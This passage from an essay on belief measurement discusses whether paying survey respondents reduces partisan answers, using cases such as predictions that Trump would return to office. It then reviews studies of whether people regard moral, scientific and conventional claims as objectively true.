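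In July 2021, some people were predicting that new evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. Among Republicans who were only asked a question about this, 14.9 per cent agreed. Among those who chose a ticket for a $500 draw instead, 14.5 per cent did. Nobody had to guess what the researchers regarded as true, because everyone would know by the end of August whether Trump had returned to office.

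These bets have weaknesses. With about 1,000 people in the first draw and 4,900 in the second, a winning ticket was worth only about 10 cents, which may not be enough to persuade a keen supporter to bet against their own candidate. The choice of ticket shows only whether someone's credence is above or below 0.5. A Republican whose credence rose from 0.05 to 0.45 after reading about fraud would have chosen the Biden ticket both times. And someone could sincerely believe there had been fraud without expecting any court to act on it, as most of the believers evidently did.

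Still, the results are good evidence that most of the people who made these predictions expected them to come true. But their tickets became worthless when the date came and Biden was president.

Malka and Adelman add that loyalty affects what people do as well as what they say, so unpaid answers may predict behaviour better than paid ones. Bullock and colleagues found some evidence for this in their first experiment. People whose answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Obama, compared with 13 points among people who earned entries in the draw. Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews found something similar when they paid people for correct answers in two ways. The gap between the parties was about 5 points when each person's own answer decided her payment and about 13 when a majority vote within her group decided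 it, presumably because a single vote rarely decides the result, so a loyal answer rarely reduces the voter's payment.

A voter can have a credence of 0.3 that unemployment rose and still argue and vote as though she were sure of it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer credences from behaviour, as Ramsey proposed. Her vote shows which side she supports, but offering her a reward that depends on the official figure is a better way to find out what she expects that figure to be.

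### Do people think there is a fact to be right about?

A person could sincerely expect inflation of 5 per cent without having a view on whether claims about inflation are true for everyone. Psychologists have asked more directly whether people think claims are true for everyone, and Pölzler and Wright (2019) describe the two usual methods in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues told children aged five to nine about Sophie, who believes that it is wrong to hit and kick other children, and Sarah, who believes that it is okay. They then asked whether only one belief was right or both were. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley showed adults a moral statement and asked whether it was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

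Studies of this kind have mostly found that people treat some moral claims as objective but not others. Pölzler and Wright list ten reasons to doubt that the questions measure whether people do this. Someone who says that two people who disagree are both right may mean that both have good reasons, or that the answer depends on the circumstances. Someone who calls a statement an opinion may mean that it is controversial or that nobody can be certain of it. Many questionnaires also leave out some views, such as that right and wrong depend on one's culture, so people who hold those views have to choose something else. In Pölzler and Wright's own survey, which explained the distinctions first and offered more options, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues.

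In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) asked 409 people, nearly all American, whether progress, knowledge and error were possible in morality, science, social conventions and personal preferences. Participants could say that these were possible objectively, possible only from the point of view of a culture or individual, or not possible. Some judged each area in general, while others judged particular statements. The table gives the percentage of "objective" answers, with the range across the three questions.

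| Area | Judged in general | Judged by particular statements |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 78–84 | 46–68 |
| Morality | 45–48 | 28–34 |
| Social conventions | 48–54 | 28–33 |
| Personal preferences | 43–50 | 23–25 |

Participants clearly separated science from the other subjects, and they treated morality much like etiquette and taste. This resembles the local relativist's distinction between whether the tomato is poisonous and how it tastes, except that nearly half of them gave an "objective" answer about personal preferences in general. They may have thought that a person can be mistaken about what she likes.

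The scientific statements, which were that the Earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami, and that the chemical formula for water is H₂O, cast more doubt on the questions. When Pölzler and colleagues asked whether a person could be in error about these, only 46 per cent of the answers were that someone could fail to grasp the objective truth. The other answers are unlikely to have come from relativists about such facts. Some participants may have said that error was impossible because they thought the answer too obvious to get wrong. Others may have chosen the option about cultures and individuals because people in different places learn different things at school. Both views are sensible, and people who hold either would still drive north to get from Miami to Boston.
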